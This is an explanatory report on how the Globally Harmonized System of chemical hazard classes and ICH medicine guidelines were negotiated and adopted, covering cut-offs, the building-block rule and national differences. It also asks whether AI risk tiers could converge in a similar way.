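# Common hazard classes for chemicals and medicines, and whether AI risk tiers could converge in the same way

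## Background: classification, hazard and risk in three fields

Before governments had common rules for classifying chemicals by how dangerous they are, the same chemical could fall into different classes in different countries. *A Comparison of Mandatory and Voluntary Approaches* (Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues, 2011) cites a case that the European Union (EU) reported in 2006. A chemical with an oral LD50 of 257 milligrams per kilogram counted as "harmful" in the EU and as "non-toxic" in India, because the two authorities applied different cutoffs to the same measurement.

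The tenth edition of the *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (United Nations, 2023) defines the LD50 ("lethal dose, 50%") as the amount of a chemical, given all at once, that kills half of a group of test animals. Laboratories state it per kilogram of body weight, so an LD50 of 257 mg/kg is about 64 milligrams for a 250-gram rat. The lower the LD50, the more poisonous the chemical. The LD50 measures only death from a single dose, so regulators need other tests for cancer, burns or the effects of small doses over many years.

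Countries also classified other hazards differently. Ta and colleagues mention chemicals that were "flammable" in one country and "very flammable" in another, and the United Nations adds that a chemical could count as a cause of cancer in one country but not in another. Exporters needed large staffs of experts to follow the rules and prepare a separate label for each market, and workers handling the same product could read different warnings.

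Governments developed the GHS, a common system for classifying chemicals that the United Nations publishes. Drug regulators and companies set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common technical requirements for medicines. AI developers and some governments have more recently begun to sort AI into risk tiers, but their tiers do not match. Whether these could converge as the chemical classes did depends on what the chemical and drug regulators agreed on, which was much less than "harmonised" suggests.

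### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm because of its own properties. For a chemical, that means its capacity to interfere with normal biological processes, or to burn, explode or corrode. Exposure is contact with the thing: how much of it reaches a person or the environment, by what route and for how long. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm once exposure comes into the account. The United Nations connects the three in what it calls a "simple formula":

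hazard × exposure = risk

This formula means that reducing either factor reduces the risk. A sealed drum of acid in a locked store and an open bucket of the same acid on a workshop floor present the same hazard but very different risks. Nobody calculates with the formula, because hazard in general has no unit.

The GHS deals almost entirely with the hazard factor. To classify a chemical, the classifier gathers the relevant data, reviews them to identify the chemical's hazards, and compares the data with agreed criteria to decide whether it counts as hazardous and to what degree. The classifier does not consider who will handle the chemical or in what quantity. An authority considers those questions later, when it decides what to require for a particular product or workplace.

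Patients are exposed to medicines on purpose, in doses that a doctor has chosen. The United Nations places this use outside the GHS because a drug regulator has already judged the risk at that dose acceptable, and the information that reaches the patient describes the risks the regulator assessed, not the intrinsic hazards of the ingredients. The same compound can therefore come under both regimes. A drum of the active ingredient may need a hazard label to protect the factory workers and hauliers who handle it, while the finished tablets go to the patient without one.

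### Classes, categories and cut-offs

A hazard class is a kind of hazard, such as acute toxicity or flammability. The tenth edition of the GHS has 17 chapters on physical hazards, ten on health hazards and two on environmental hazards. A hazard category is a grade within a class, and Category 1 is the highest. Oral acute toxicity has five categories and flammable liquids have four. In some classes, such as carcinogenicity, the categories grade the strength of the evidence rather than the severity of the harm. Category numbers are comparable only within a class. A flammable liquid and a poison that are both in Category 2 are not necessarily equally hazardous, and the United Nations warns against comparing categories across classes.

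A cut-off is the measured value at which one category ends and the next begins. For oral acute toxicity, the cut-offs are LD50 values. The cut-offs in the table below come from the *GHS HAZCOM Chemical Hygiene Pocket Guide* of CSUDH, a Californian state university, and the label wording comes from *Assigning hazard categories*, by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency.

| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Signal word | Statement on the label |
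|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | above 5, up to 50 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | above 50, up to 300 | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | above 300, up to 2,000 | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | above 2,000, up to 5,000 | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

A chemical with an LD50 of 257 mg/kg falls in Category 3, "Toxic if swallowed", which is a stronger warning than either the EU or India gave it before. At 310 mg/kg it would have fallen in Category 4, which has a milder signal word. No biological change takes place at 300 mg/kg, so the cut-off there is a convention that the experts who wrote the criteria had to choose. Toxicologists cannot find a cut-off by measuring LD50s, so countries can only get a common one by agreeing on it.

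Many hazard classes have no scale as convenient as the LD50. Their criteria are partly or wholly qualitative, and applying them takes expert judgement. The GHS provides decision trees for eye irritation, explosives and some other classes.

Mixtures need another kind of cut-off, based on concentration. The EU's rules class a mixture as a skin irritant if it contains 10% or more of an irritant substance. Ta and colleagues give the example of a mixture with 5% of an irritant and 0.8% of a corrosive. Neither ingredient reaches its own limit, but the rules multiply the corrosive's concentration by ten before adding the two together. The total is 10 × 0.8 + 5 = 13, which is above 10, so the mixture is classed as an irritant. Criteria can therefore include a method of calculation, and two countries with identical lists of classes could still classify the same mixture differently because they calculate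 differently.

### Who runs each system, and what legal force it has

The GHS is a document, known as the Purple Book, that sets out classification criteria and rules for labels and safety data sheets, which tell people who work with a chemical about its dangers. The United Nations first published it in 2003 and revises it about every two years. The current, eleventh edition came out on 12 September 2025, according to *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025), by the compliance consultancy CIRS Group. A sub-committee of government experts under the UN's Economic and Social Council maintains the text. The UN training institute UNITAR's guide, *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), describes it as "not a regulation or a standard", and *Background*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, classes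 it as a non-binding agreement and not a treaty. It binds companies only where a country or bloc writes it into law, as the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt's *Globally Harmonised System (GHS)* explains. The EU did so with a regulation in 2008. The United States has a workplace rule, *Hazard communication* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, which is intended to be consistent with the GHS. Countries may leave parts of the system out, and many have not adopted it. UNITAR's guide repeats an earlier UN estimate that it was not in operation in more than 120 countries. A global framework that governments and others adopted in 2023 aims to close that gap by 2030.

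The ICH, by contrast, is an organisation whose members write guidelines on how companies should test a medicine and document the results before applying to sell it. The authorities and industry associations of the United States, Europe and Japan founded it in 1990 (BfArM, *ICH*). Since 2015 it has been an association under Swiss law, governed by an assembly of all members and a management committee (Graduate Institute, 2019). By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, 2026).

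The legal force of ICH guidelines varies by country. Member regulators adopt the guidelines and "are expected to implement them", according to the European Medicines Agency's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues them as guidance documents. According to FDA's *Guidances*, such documents generally do not bind the agency or the public, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Switzerland regards the guidelines as the state of the art, though Swissmedic's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)* lists those it has not yet fully implemented. The Egyptian Drug Authority (2026) went furthest of these, adopting the ICH's entire series on the quality of medicines as "binding technical references". In all of these places, the national or regional authority,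 not the ICH, decides whether to approve a medicine.

An AI risk tier is a grade that a company or law assigns to an AI model, system or use to determine which safeguards or legal duties apply. No international body maintains a common set of tiers. Many leading developers wrote their own risk frameworks, often with tiers, to meet voluntary commitments made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. The EU's AI Act is legally binding, and a draft of its accompanying code of practice called on developers of general-purpose models to use tiers. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) found in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that these approaches diverged and were sometimes incompatible. They also observed that who sets the levels is a political question and that, without regulation, governments had been leaving the decision to companies.

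It is less clear for AI than for chemicals whether the tiers grade hazard or risk. Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm, which is risk. Developers, however, have mostly measured capability, by scoring how well a model does on a set of tasks. One such evaluation tests how much a model improves people's ability to synthesise dangerous biological agents, compared with an internet search. A capability is closer to a hazard, because it belongs to the model, while the resulting harm also depends on who uses the model, what skills they have and what defences they meet. Unlike an LD50, which has its own uncertainties, a capability score is only a lower bound, since better prompting may get more out of the model than the test did.

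### Five things that can be harmonised

"Harmonising" a classification can mean any of five things, and an agreement can cover only some of them.

1. Vocabulary: the terms, the wording of labels and the formats of documents.
2. Classification criteria: the rules, cut-offs included, that turn evidence into a category.
3. Test methods: the procedures that produce the evidence.
4. Results for a given item: the category that this chemical, or this model, ends up in.
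5. Legal consequences: what a company must do, or may not do, because of the category.

A shared word does not fix a cut-off, so the EU and India could have agreed to use the word "harmful" and still disagreed about whether it applied at 257 mg/kg. Shared criteria do not always require shared tests either. For health and environmental hazards, the GHS is "test method neutral", meaning that any scientifically sound and validated method can be used if it produces mutually acceptable data. For physical hazards such as flammability and explosivity, however, the criteria are tied to specific tests.

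Agreement on criteria also does not guarantee the same results. The United Nations designed the GHS so that companies could classify their own products, and two companies can put the same substance in different categories if they have different data or their experts judge the same data differently. Even when the category is the same, the consequences may differ, because the United Nations expressly left risk assessment and risk management decisions, such as limits on workers' exposure to a chemical, outside the GHS. Medicines regulation similarly separates the format of the evidence from the decision. The ICH's Common Technical Document gives companies one format for the file they submit in Europe, Japan and the United States, but each authority makes its own decision.

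The European Commission gave the basic argument for common chemical classes in its 2007 proposal. As the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2007) summarises it, chemicals are traded globally and "their hazards are the same around the world", so the description of a hazard should not differ between countries. This is a good argument for common vocabulary, criteria and results. It does not extend to legal consequences, because these depend on exposure and on how much risk a society accepts, which do differ between countries.

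The questions are therefore which of the five things have been achieved for chemicals and medicines, and which could be achieved for AI risk tiers and model evaluations. The answer for AI depends largely on whether the Commission's premise has a counterpart there. A copy of a model is the same file in every country. But if Caputo and colleagues are right that the threat also depends on users and their surroundings, then expected harm can differ between countries, and only tiers based on capability could reasonably be the same everywhere.

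## How four existing systems became one set of chemical hazard classes

The negotiators built the GHS mainly from four systems that were already in force, though they also looked at other countries' rules. In 1992 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, reported on how much work it would take to harmonise the existing systems for classifying and labelling chemicals, and concluded that these four were "major". The United Nations lists them as the US requirements for workplaces, consumers and pesticides; the Canadian requirements for the same three areas; the EU's directives on dangerous substances and mixtures; and the UN's own model rules for transporting dangerous goods. India's rules, under which a chemical with an LD50 of 257 mg/kg counted as non-toxic, were not among the four.

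There were more than four sets of rules to begin with. In the United States alone, the agencies for workplace safety, transport, the environment and consumer products each had their own requirements, according to *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labeling* (2019) from OSHA, the workplace safety agency. One American agency could consider a product flammable or toxic while another did not. Some multinational companies estimated that their products came under more than 100 sets of hazard communication rules worldwide.

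Only the transport rules already worked across borders. In 1953 the UN's Economic and Social Council set up a committee of experts on dangerous goods, which published its first recommendations in 1956. Many states later wrote these into their transport law, and the international bodies for shipping and aviation used them too. The OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries, therefore described transport as the only sector with largely harmonised classes and labels (*Harmonised Integrated Classification System for Human Health and Environmental Hazards*, 2001).

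Governments could not simply extend the transport rules to factories and shops, though. The rules covered physical hazards and acute poisoning, the hazards that matter in a transport accident, but left out effects such as cancer that can follow years of exposure. In many countries they also differed from the rules for other sectors.

### The mandate and the division of work

The mandate came from the 1992 UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro. Its action plan, Agenda 21, called for a "globally harmonized hazard classification and compatible labelling system" by 2000, if feasible. It called only for "compatible" labelling because, according to the OECD, common classification looked feasible but common labels might not suit every sector. OSHA calls this mandate the single most important force behind the GHS.

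No international organisation covered the whole subject, so a Coordinating Group divided the work by existing expertise. The OECD, which publishes standard methods for testing chemicals, took health and environmental hazards, including those of mixtures. The UN transport experts took physical hazards, working with the ILO. The ILO, which had long experience with workplace labels and data sheets, took hazard communication. The Coordinating Group set the scope and principles and assembled the parts.

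The harmonization process worked by consensus, and people from outside government took part. The attendance list for a May 2000 meeting, in the United Nations' *Global harmonization of systems of classification and labelling of chemicals* (2000), includes officials from North America, Europe, Japan, China, Brazil and Australia. It also includes staff of Procter & Gamble, Shell, Union Carbide and Eli Lilly, an international chemical workers' union and a firefighters' committee.

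Poorer countries had much less say. The health criteria came from the OECD, which then had 29 member countries, all industrialised. At the May 2000 meeting, some participants also worried that the UN transport committee, with 24 voting countries, had too few developing countries.

### The principles

Early on, the Coordinating Group adopted ten principles, several of which addressed objections that could have ended the talks. One principle was that harmonisation should not reduce the protection of workers, consumers, the general public or the environment. Without this principle, a country with strict rules would have had good reason to stay out. The principle probably also led the negotiators towards scales with more categories, since dropping a category that one country relied on would have reduced protection there.

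Another principle was that every existing system would have to change. This ruled out the simplest solution, which was for everyone to adopt the largest market's rules. It also made the changes easier to defend at home, because trading partners would have to make changes too. The principle came with a promise of transitional measures.

Old test data would stay valid. A company that had measured an LD50 in 1985 could use it to look up the new category, so it would have to pay for new labels but not for new tests on rats. The OECD conceded that the quality of older studies could be hard to determine and left such cases to expert judgement. The United Nations' current wording is slightly stricter and refers to "validated" data.

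Classification would also rest on intrinsic hazard alone. In the OECD's 2001 text, the process refers "only" to hazards arising from a chemical's intrinsic properties. The tenth edition of the GHS changes this to "principally" because, according to a footnote, some hazards depend on the chemical's physical state, such as its pressure or temperature, or on what it produces when it meets water. For example, nitrogen makes up most of the air, but a steel cylinder of compressed nitrogen can explode in a fire. The exception is small, and classification still does not depend on how many people are exposed.

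That question belonged to risk management, which the negotiators left out of the agreement. The United Nations says this was because national authorities are "best placed" to choose their own measures. The Coordinating Group also adopted a written clarification of the scope so that all participants knew what they were negotiating.

These limits on scope probably helped governments agree as much as the technical work did, because a government that accepted a common cut-off for "toxic" gave up very little control over toxic chemicals on its territory.

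### How the OECD group reached agreement

The OECD set up an advisory group in 1994 to write the health and environmental criteria. It built on the work a smaller OECD clearing house had done from 1991 to 1993 on acute toxicity to humans and aquatic life. The group followed the same four steps for each kind of harm.

1. It analysed the existing classification systems, including the scientific basis of their criteria and the reasons for them.
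2. It drafted a harmonised system with criteria for each category, and amended the draft after discussion.
3. It tried to reach consensus on the revised draft. If that failed, it wrote the disputed items into the draft as alternatives.
4. It sent the final proposal to the OECD's joint meeting of chemicals committees for approval, and from there to the Coordinating Group.

With the fallback in step 3, a dispute over one cut-off did not have to delay a whole chapter, and whoever worked on the draft next could see exactly what was left to decide. The group needed to compromise more on some points than on others. Some elements were already the same in all the major systems. For some kinds of harm, none of the existing systems had criteria, and the group wrote new ones.

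The group compromised on skin irritation, for example. The existing systems classed different shares of tested substances as irritants, and the group aimed for criteria within that range. It expected to class somewhat more substances as irritants than some of the old systems did and fewer than others. The test procedure drew on the EU's. A laboratory scores redness and swelling separately over three days, and the test is positive if at least two of three animals reach a set average score.

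A category that covers fewer substances than the strictest existing system appears to reduce protection somewhere. The group offered a second, optional category for mild irritants, which presumably let stricter authorities keep their coverage. For corrosive substances, it similarly created one category for everyone and up to three subcategories, modelled on the transport rules, for authorities that wanted finer distinctions.

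The work took about a decade. By November 1998 the OECD's joint meeting had endorsed the criteria for single substances in most classes, including acute toxicity, cancer and harm to reproduction. In November 2000 it endorsed the criteria for damage to specific organs and most of the rules for mixtures. It endorsed the last mixture rules, for skin and eye damage and for harm to aquatic life, in mid-2001.

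### What was settled and what was stuck in May 2000

When the Coordinating Group met in Geneva on 25 and 26 May 2000, the system was still unfinished, although 2000 was the target year set at Rio. The draft record of the meeting shows which parts had been easy to complete.

The ILO's working group had agreed on the standard format with 16 headings as the only option for safety data sheets. A common order of headings is vocabulary in the sense used in the previous section. It requires companies to rearrange their documents but does not reclassify any chemical from "harmful" to "toxic".

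Aerosols were the only physical hazard still unresolved, because the EU and US industry could not agree on criteria and levels. They had agreed on the test methods, so they could in principle have tested the same spray can in the same way, obtained the same result, and still disagreed about whether to call it flammable. Agreeing on how to measure a hazard therefore did not guarantee that they would agree on where to set the cutoffs, even though they had similar economies and good laboratories. They eventually settled, and the published system included a class for flammable aerosols.

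Work on mixtures was further behind. The experts had agreed on substances that cause allergies and were close on acute toxicity, but most other health effects needed more work. Work on some kinds of harm had barely started. Canada was preparing a paper on aspiration, the danger that a swallowed liquid enters the lungs, and had agreed to lead on chemicals that become toxic on contact with water. Of the two, only aspiration now has its own chapter in the GHS.

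Eight years after Rio, a German official reported that the secretariat of the Basel Convention, the treaty on hazardous waste, was developing criteria for chemical waste that differed significantly from those of the GHS. He offered to contact the secretariat.

By then the group had a realistic timetable, and its members expected formal UN approval in December 2002. The OECD sent its criteria to a new UN sub-committee in June 2001. The United Nations' *Classification criteria for health hazards and hazards to the environment (including mixtures)* (2001) reproduces them. The parent committee approved the whole system in December 2002, as expected, and the Economic and Social Council endorsed it in July 2003.

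The target date for putting the system into practice was much less realistic. An intergovernmental forum was about to propose worldwide adoption by 2008. The chair of the transport committee called that very ambitious, while others at the meeting thought the date arbitrary but useful, since the GHS was not binding. The technical work also continues. According to CIRS Group, draft amendments of July 2026 for a twelfth edition again concern physical hazards, including the boundaries of the explosives class.

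### Acute toxicity: five categories for different users

The oral cut-offs for acute toxicity are 5, 50, 300, 2,000 and 5,000 mg/kg (see the table in the previous section). The group also had to set cut-offs for chemicals absorbed through the skin or inhaled. Inhalation cut-offs use the LC50, the concentration in air that kills half of the test animals, here after four hours of exposure. The table in this section gives the highest value in each category for skin contact and inhalation. The values come from the United Nations' *Health Hazards* (2009), part of the GHS's third edition.

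| Category | Skin (mg/kg) | Gases (parts per million) | Vapours (mg per litre) | Dusts and mists (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 200 | 500 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 5,000 | equivalent doses | equivalent doses | equivalent doses |

The two ends of the scale served different users. The values for Category 1 came from the transport sector, which needs to separate extremely toxic chemicals from very toxic ones. It used the values to assign chemicals to packing groups, which determine how strong the packaging must be.

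Category 5 is for chemicals of fairly low toxicity that could still endanger vulnerable people. According to a slide from an OSHA workshop, *Exceptions* (2006), the broad scale was meant to protect children from consumer products, and OSHA, which protects adults at work, was unlikely to adopt all five categories. OSHA also expected the transport sector to use only Categories 1 to 3. The scale therefore has more categories than some of its main users need, because it has to include those that others need.

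Category 5 also differs from the others in that the OECD group discouraged animal testing in its range. The group did not want laboratories to give animals enormous doses just to establish that a chemical was slightly toxic. A chemical can enter the category on other evidence, for example if any animal dies in a test at doses up to the Category 4 limit, or if an expert confirms significant signs of poisoning other than diarrhoea, raised hair or an ungroomed coat.

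According to OSHA, the transport rules, its own standard, Canada's workplace system and the EU's directives all had to change their acute toxicity criteria, in line with the principle that everyone must change. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scale illustrates how classifications can differ. It has four categories, with cut-offs at 50, 500 and 5,000 mg/kg, as set out in *SAR and QSAR modeling of a large collection of LD50 rat acute oral toxicity data*. Chemicals with LD50s of 257 and 400 mg/kg are both "moderately toxic" on the EPA's scale, but the GHS puts them in different categories because it has a cut-off at 300. Old data stay valid, so the EU's classification of the chemical at 257 changed from "harmful" to "toxic" without retesting or any other new evidence.

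The scale has to work for mixtures as well, and most mixtures have never been through an animal test of their own. If the LD50 of each toxic ingredient is known, the classifier can estimate the mixture's toxicity with a formula:

100 ÷ (estimate for the mixture) = sum over the toxic ingredients of (percentage ÷ LD50)

For a 10% solution of the 257 mg/kg chemical in water, the sum includes only the chemical, because water is treated as non-toxic. The sum is 10 ÷ 257, or about 0.039. Dividing 100 by that sum gives an estimate of about 2,570 mg/kg, which puts the solution in Category 5.

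If the classifier knows only that the ingredient is in Category 3, it uses the GHS stand-in value for that category, which is 100 mg/kg for oral toxicity. The sum becomes 10 ÷ 100 and the estimate is 1,000 mg/kg, which puts the same solution in Category 4 with a stronger warning. The stand-in values are deliberately cautious, so a company that passes on the category without the measurement makes its customers' labels more severe.

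The cut-offs have changed over time. For gases, the upper limit of Category 4 was 5,000 parts per million in the OECD's text and in a draft of the GHS from the United Nations (2002), but 20,000 parts per million in the 2009 edition. A gas with an LC50 of 10,000 parts per million had therefore moved into Category 4 by 2009. The members could agree on a cut-off without first finding the right one, because they could later change it together.

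### Cancer: categories of evidence

The carcinogenicity categories look similar to those for acute toxicity, but the numbers mean something else. The OECD group sorted carcinogens as follows:

- Category 1A: known to have the potential to cause cancer in humans, largely on human evidence.
- Category 1B: presumed to have that potential, largely on animal evidence.
- Category 2: suspected of it, on human or animal evidence too weak for Category 1.

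The group borrowed its terms for the strength of evidence from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization. Animal evidence is normally "sufficient" if the chemical causes malignant tumours in at least two species, or in two independent studies of one species. It is "limited" if, for example, it comes from a single experiment. Experts then weigh other factors, such as whether the tumours appear in several organs and whether the mechanism could operate in humans.

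These categories do not measure potency, the dose a chemical needs to cause cancer. A weak carcinogen with decades of factory health records can be in Category 1A, while a much stronger one with only one worrying rat study can be in Category 2. According to the OECD text, the classification does not indicate the level of cancer risk from using a chemical.

The negotiators knew about this gap. A working group on carcinogens that met in Washington in October 1995 noted that the dose causing tumours in half of the test animals varied between carcinogens by a factor of more than 100 million. Some countries already sorted carcinogens into high, medium and low potency to decide how much of one a product could contain before it needed a label. The working group agreed that the idea was worth exploring, but warned against any ranking finer than factors of ten, because species respond differently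 and laboratories test differently. Six years later the OECD still listed methods for estimating potency as work to be done. The negotiators agreed on categories of evidence rather than wait for those methods.

### The dispute over hazard-based classification

Twenty years later, that decision is central to a long argument over whether governments should regulate chemicals by hazard or by risk. Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021) argue in *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy* that the real problem is that some hazard classes are too crude. They distinguish three ways to describe a hazard: a yes-or-no answer, a few bands of severity or potency, and a continuous scale from which a regulator can derive a safe dose. The GHS uses bands for acute toxicity. For cancer, they argue, it gives only a yes-or-no answer, because its categories grade how sure the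 experts are, not how dangerous the chemical is.

In their view, a yes-or-no class makes sense only if no dose is harmless and every carcinogen therefore deserves the same treatment. They argue that some carcinogens have doses below which there is no concern, and they cite EU guidance in which the amounts needed to cause tumours vary by a factor of up to a billion. By comparison, the limits for acute oral toxicity differ by a factor of one thousand between Category 1 and Category 5. When weak and strong carcinogens share a class, regulators tend to ban or allow them together, and each side in a dispute gathers evidence to win its case for or against classifying a chemical as a carcinogen. One of the ten authors worked for the pesticide company Syngenta, which has an interest in the outcome, but the range of doses comes from the EU guidance.

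The defence of the GHS is that it was never meant to determine how regulators treat a chemical. Two carcinogens can carry the same label while a regulator sets exposure limits for them that differ a thousandfold. The United Nations even includes an annex in the GHS on labelling consumer products by the likelihood of injury. On this view, when a ban treats weak and strong chemicals alike, the fault lies with the law that imposes it. One of Doe and colleagues' own examples supports this. Once the EU classifies a pesticide as an endocrine disruptor, meaning that it harms health by interfering with hormones, the company cannot get it authorised. The EU chose that consequence, and endocrine disruption is not a GHS class.

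This answers the complaint about bans well, but not the complaint about potency. Exposure depends on where and how people use a chemical, so it makes sense to leave it to each regulator. Potency is a property of the chemical, just as an LD50 is. The principle of intrinsic hazard would have allowed the negotiators to include it, but they had no agreed way to measure it.

The EU has since partly solved this problem. An expert group sorted carcinogens into three potency bands by the daily dose that gives tumours to a quarter of the test animals: high below 1 mg/kg, medium from 1 to 100, and low above 100. Doe and colleagues point out that the EU uses these bands only to set concentration limits for mixtures. They would like the EU to use the bands for the hazard categories too.

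Concentration limits specific to one chemical can still change a label. Ta and colleagues cite hexamethylphosphoric triamide, a Category 1B carcinogen. The EU's general limit for such substances in a mixture is 0.1%, but the limit for this one is 0.01%. A mixture containing 0.05% of it must therefore carry the cancer warning, while the same amount of a Category 1B carcinogen under the general limit would not require one.

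## The building-block rule and what countries did with it

The negotiators put more hazard classes and categories into the GHS than any single authority needed, so they let governments choose among them. Under the building-block rule, each class, and each category within a class, is a block that a government may adopt or leave out. A government may also adopt different blocks for different sectors, such as factories and shops.

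### The rule and its restrictions

The freedom to leave blocks out has limits, which the United Nations sets out in the tenth edition:

- A government that adopts a category should not alter its cut-offs or concentration limits.
- A government that adopts a category should also adopt every higher category in that class. Its selection therefore always includes Category 1 and has no gaps.
- It may merge neighbouring sub-categories, such as 1A and 1B for carcinogens, if it keeps the original names or numbers. It should not merge whole categories if that would renumber the rest.

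The wording is "should" throughout because the GHS is not binding. According to the United Nations (2011), the second edition, published in 2007, added guidance on how to interpret the building-block approach.

Because the cut-offs are fixed, a category number means the same thing everywhere. A factory buyer who reads "Category 3" for oral toxicity knows that the LD50 is between 50 and 300 mg/kg, whichever country the drum came from. If India had adopted Category 3 with an upper limit of 200 mg/kg, the chemical at 257 mg/kg would again have had two classifications, arguably a worse situation than before the GHS because this time the shared name would have hidden the difference.

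The restriction on gaps stops a country from warning about mild poisons while ignoring severe ones. It also cuts the number of possible selections from five categories from 32 (2⁵) to six: none, Category 1 alone, Categories 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. Any two countries that apply the class and have the same data will therefore agree on every chemical in the categories both have adopted.

The restriction on renumbering keeps a category number from meaning different things in different countries. For acute toxicity, Categories 1 and 2 both carry the statement "Fatal if swallowed", so a country might want to combine them as Category 1. The next category, "Toxic if swallowed", would then become Category 2, and "Category 2" on a data sheet could mean an LD50 of at most 50 mg/kg or of up to 300 mg/kg, depending on the country. Merging Categories 1A and 1B for carcinogens causes less confusion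 because Category 2 keeps its number and meaning, though readers no longer learn whether the evidence came mainly from humans or from animals.

Two categories are exempt from the requirement to adopt everything above them, because they describe a different kind of harm, not a milder grade of the same one. One covers temporary effects on an organ and is Category 3 of the GHS class for organ damage from a single exposure. The other covers harm to or through breast milk and belongs to the class for reproductive toxicity. A country can adopt or omit either one separately.

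In the United Nations' view, a government that follows these restrictions has implemented the GHS appropriately, however few blocks it chose. The UN encourages countries to use identical categories within each sector and hopes that worldwide use will "eventually lead to a fully harmonized situation". The GHS contains no deadline or procedure for getting there.

### A substance with an LD50 of 2,500 mg/kg

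A substance with an oral LD50 of 2,500 mg/kg belongs in Category 5 under the full GHS, and its label carries the statement "May be harmful if swallowed".

The EU adopted only Categories 1 to 4 for acute toxicity, so its scale ends at 2,000 mg/kg. A Category 5 substance has no acute toxicity classification there and needs no hazard label unless it has some other hazard. A manufacturer in China, which adopted Category 5, prints the warning for the home market, and the German importer removes it. Both labels comply with the GHS, and the two countries agree on the substance's measured toxicity.

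An absent warning is therefore less informative than a present one. In the EU, a substance without an acute toxicity label may have an LD50 of 2,500 or 25,000 mg/kg. The buyer can be sure only that it is above 2,000 mg/kg, and can't be sure of that unless someone has assessed the substance's acute toxicity.

Leaving out a category also affects which data exist. The OECD's standard tests for acute oral toxicity normally stop at 2,000 mg/kg, partly to spare animals. So a European company may have a result that reads only "above 2,000", which is enough at home. If it exports to China, it cannot tell from that result whether the substance belongs in Category 5 or in no category, and it has to rely on the other evidence that Category 5 allows.

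How much the EU's omission matters is debatable. It probably makes little difference to a factory worker in Germany, but it also applies to consumer products and may matter slightly more to a parent who keeps the same liquid under the sink.

### What five systems adopted

The table compares the categories in four national or regional systems and in the UN's model rules for transport. The EU's categories come from its 2008 regulation as amended, China's from its GB 30000 standards and Japan's from the standard JIS Z 7252. The US entries cover only the workplace rule. According to OSHA's *International Programs*, that rule followed the third edition of the UN's Globally Harmonized System from 2012 and has primarily followed the seventh since 2024.

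| System | GHS edition | Acute oral toxicity | Flammable liquids | Environmental hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mostly the seventh | 1–4 | 1–3 | Aquatic: acute 1, long-term 1–4. Ozone layer |
| US workplace rule | Primarily the seventh | 1–4 | 1–4 | None |
| China | Fourth for the classes (2013), eighth for the general rules (2024) | 1–5 | 1–4 | Aquatic: acute 1–3, long-term 1–4. Ozone layer |
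| Japan | Sixth (2019 standard) | 1–4 | 1–4 | Aquatic: acute 1–3, long-term 1–4. Ozone layer |
| Transport | Tenth | 1–3 | 1–3 | Aquatic: acute 1, long-term 1–2 |

Every selection in the table starts at Category 1 and has no gaps, so in these classes the rule has worked as intended. China comes closest to the full set.

None of the others is stricter than the rest on every hazard. Category 4 for flammable liquids covers those with a flash point (the lowest temperature at which the vapour can ignite) above 60 °C and up to 93 °C. A liquid with a flash point of 75 °C is in Category 4 in the United States, China and Japan but has no flammability classification in the EU. However, the EU classifies many chemicals as hazardous to aquatic life that the American workplace rule does not.

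That last omission reflects OSHA's legal mandate more than any view of the hazard. OSHA's job is to protect workers, and it has no authority over harm to aquatic life. If the agreement had required each adopting authority to take every block, OSHA would have had to regulate outside its own statute.

Transport regulators left out the most, and their rules still do not cover cancer or other long-term effects. The United Nations did not expect them to adopt the GHS signal words or hazard statements either. A drum of a carcinogen can therefore travel without a cancer warning on its transport markings and properly be given one when it reaches the factory.

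### One country, several systems

The row for the US workplace rule covers only one of the four main sectors in the United States. American transport rules also use GHS criteria because they follow the UN model rules. The Environmental Protection Agency has not adopted the GHS for pesticide labels, nor has the Consumer Product Safety Commission for household products. Both still classify under their own, older laws.

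For example, the EPA classes a pesticide with an oral LD50 of 2,500 mg/kg as "slightly toxic", because the value falls between 500 and 5,000 mg/kg. Its label carries the signal word "Caution", which the GHS does not use. Under OSHA's criteria, the same product would have no acute toxicity classification. Two American agencies can still disagree about whether a product is toxic, as they could before the GHS.

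The United States is not unusual in having a partial system. UNITAR (2024) distinguishes four sectors (workplaces, agriculture, transport and consumer products) and warns that a country that applies the GHS in workplaces may not apply it to pesticides. That omission is serious for many poorer countries, where pesticides are among the most dangerous chemicals people handle.

### Choosing an edition

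Countries also choose which edition of the GHS to follow, though the building-block rule does not mention editions. This choice can matter as much as a deliberate opt-out, because an old edition lacks every block added later. Datacor's *GHS Implementation by Country* (2023), a list by a software company, reports that Abu Dhabi had not implemented the classes for desensitised explosives and chemicals under pressure or the newer subdivisions of flammable gas. The UN introduced all of these between the sixth and eighth editions. It seems more likely that Abu Dhabi's rules predate these additions or rest on an older text than that Abu Dhabi considered and rejected them.

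In July 2024, the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), an industry body, complained to other GHS supporters that the UN publishes a new edition of the GHS every two years, while many countries need eight to ten years to update their regulations (UNITAR, *Global Partnership to Implement the GHS*, 2024). The ICCA also listed differing editions and building blocks among the obstacles for countries, and asked for governments to coordinate the timing of their updates.

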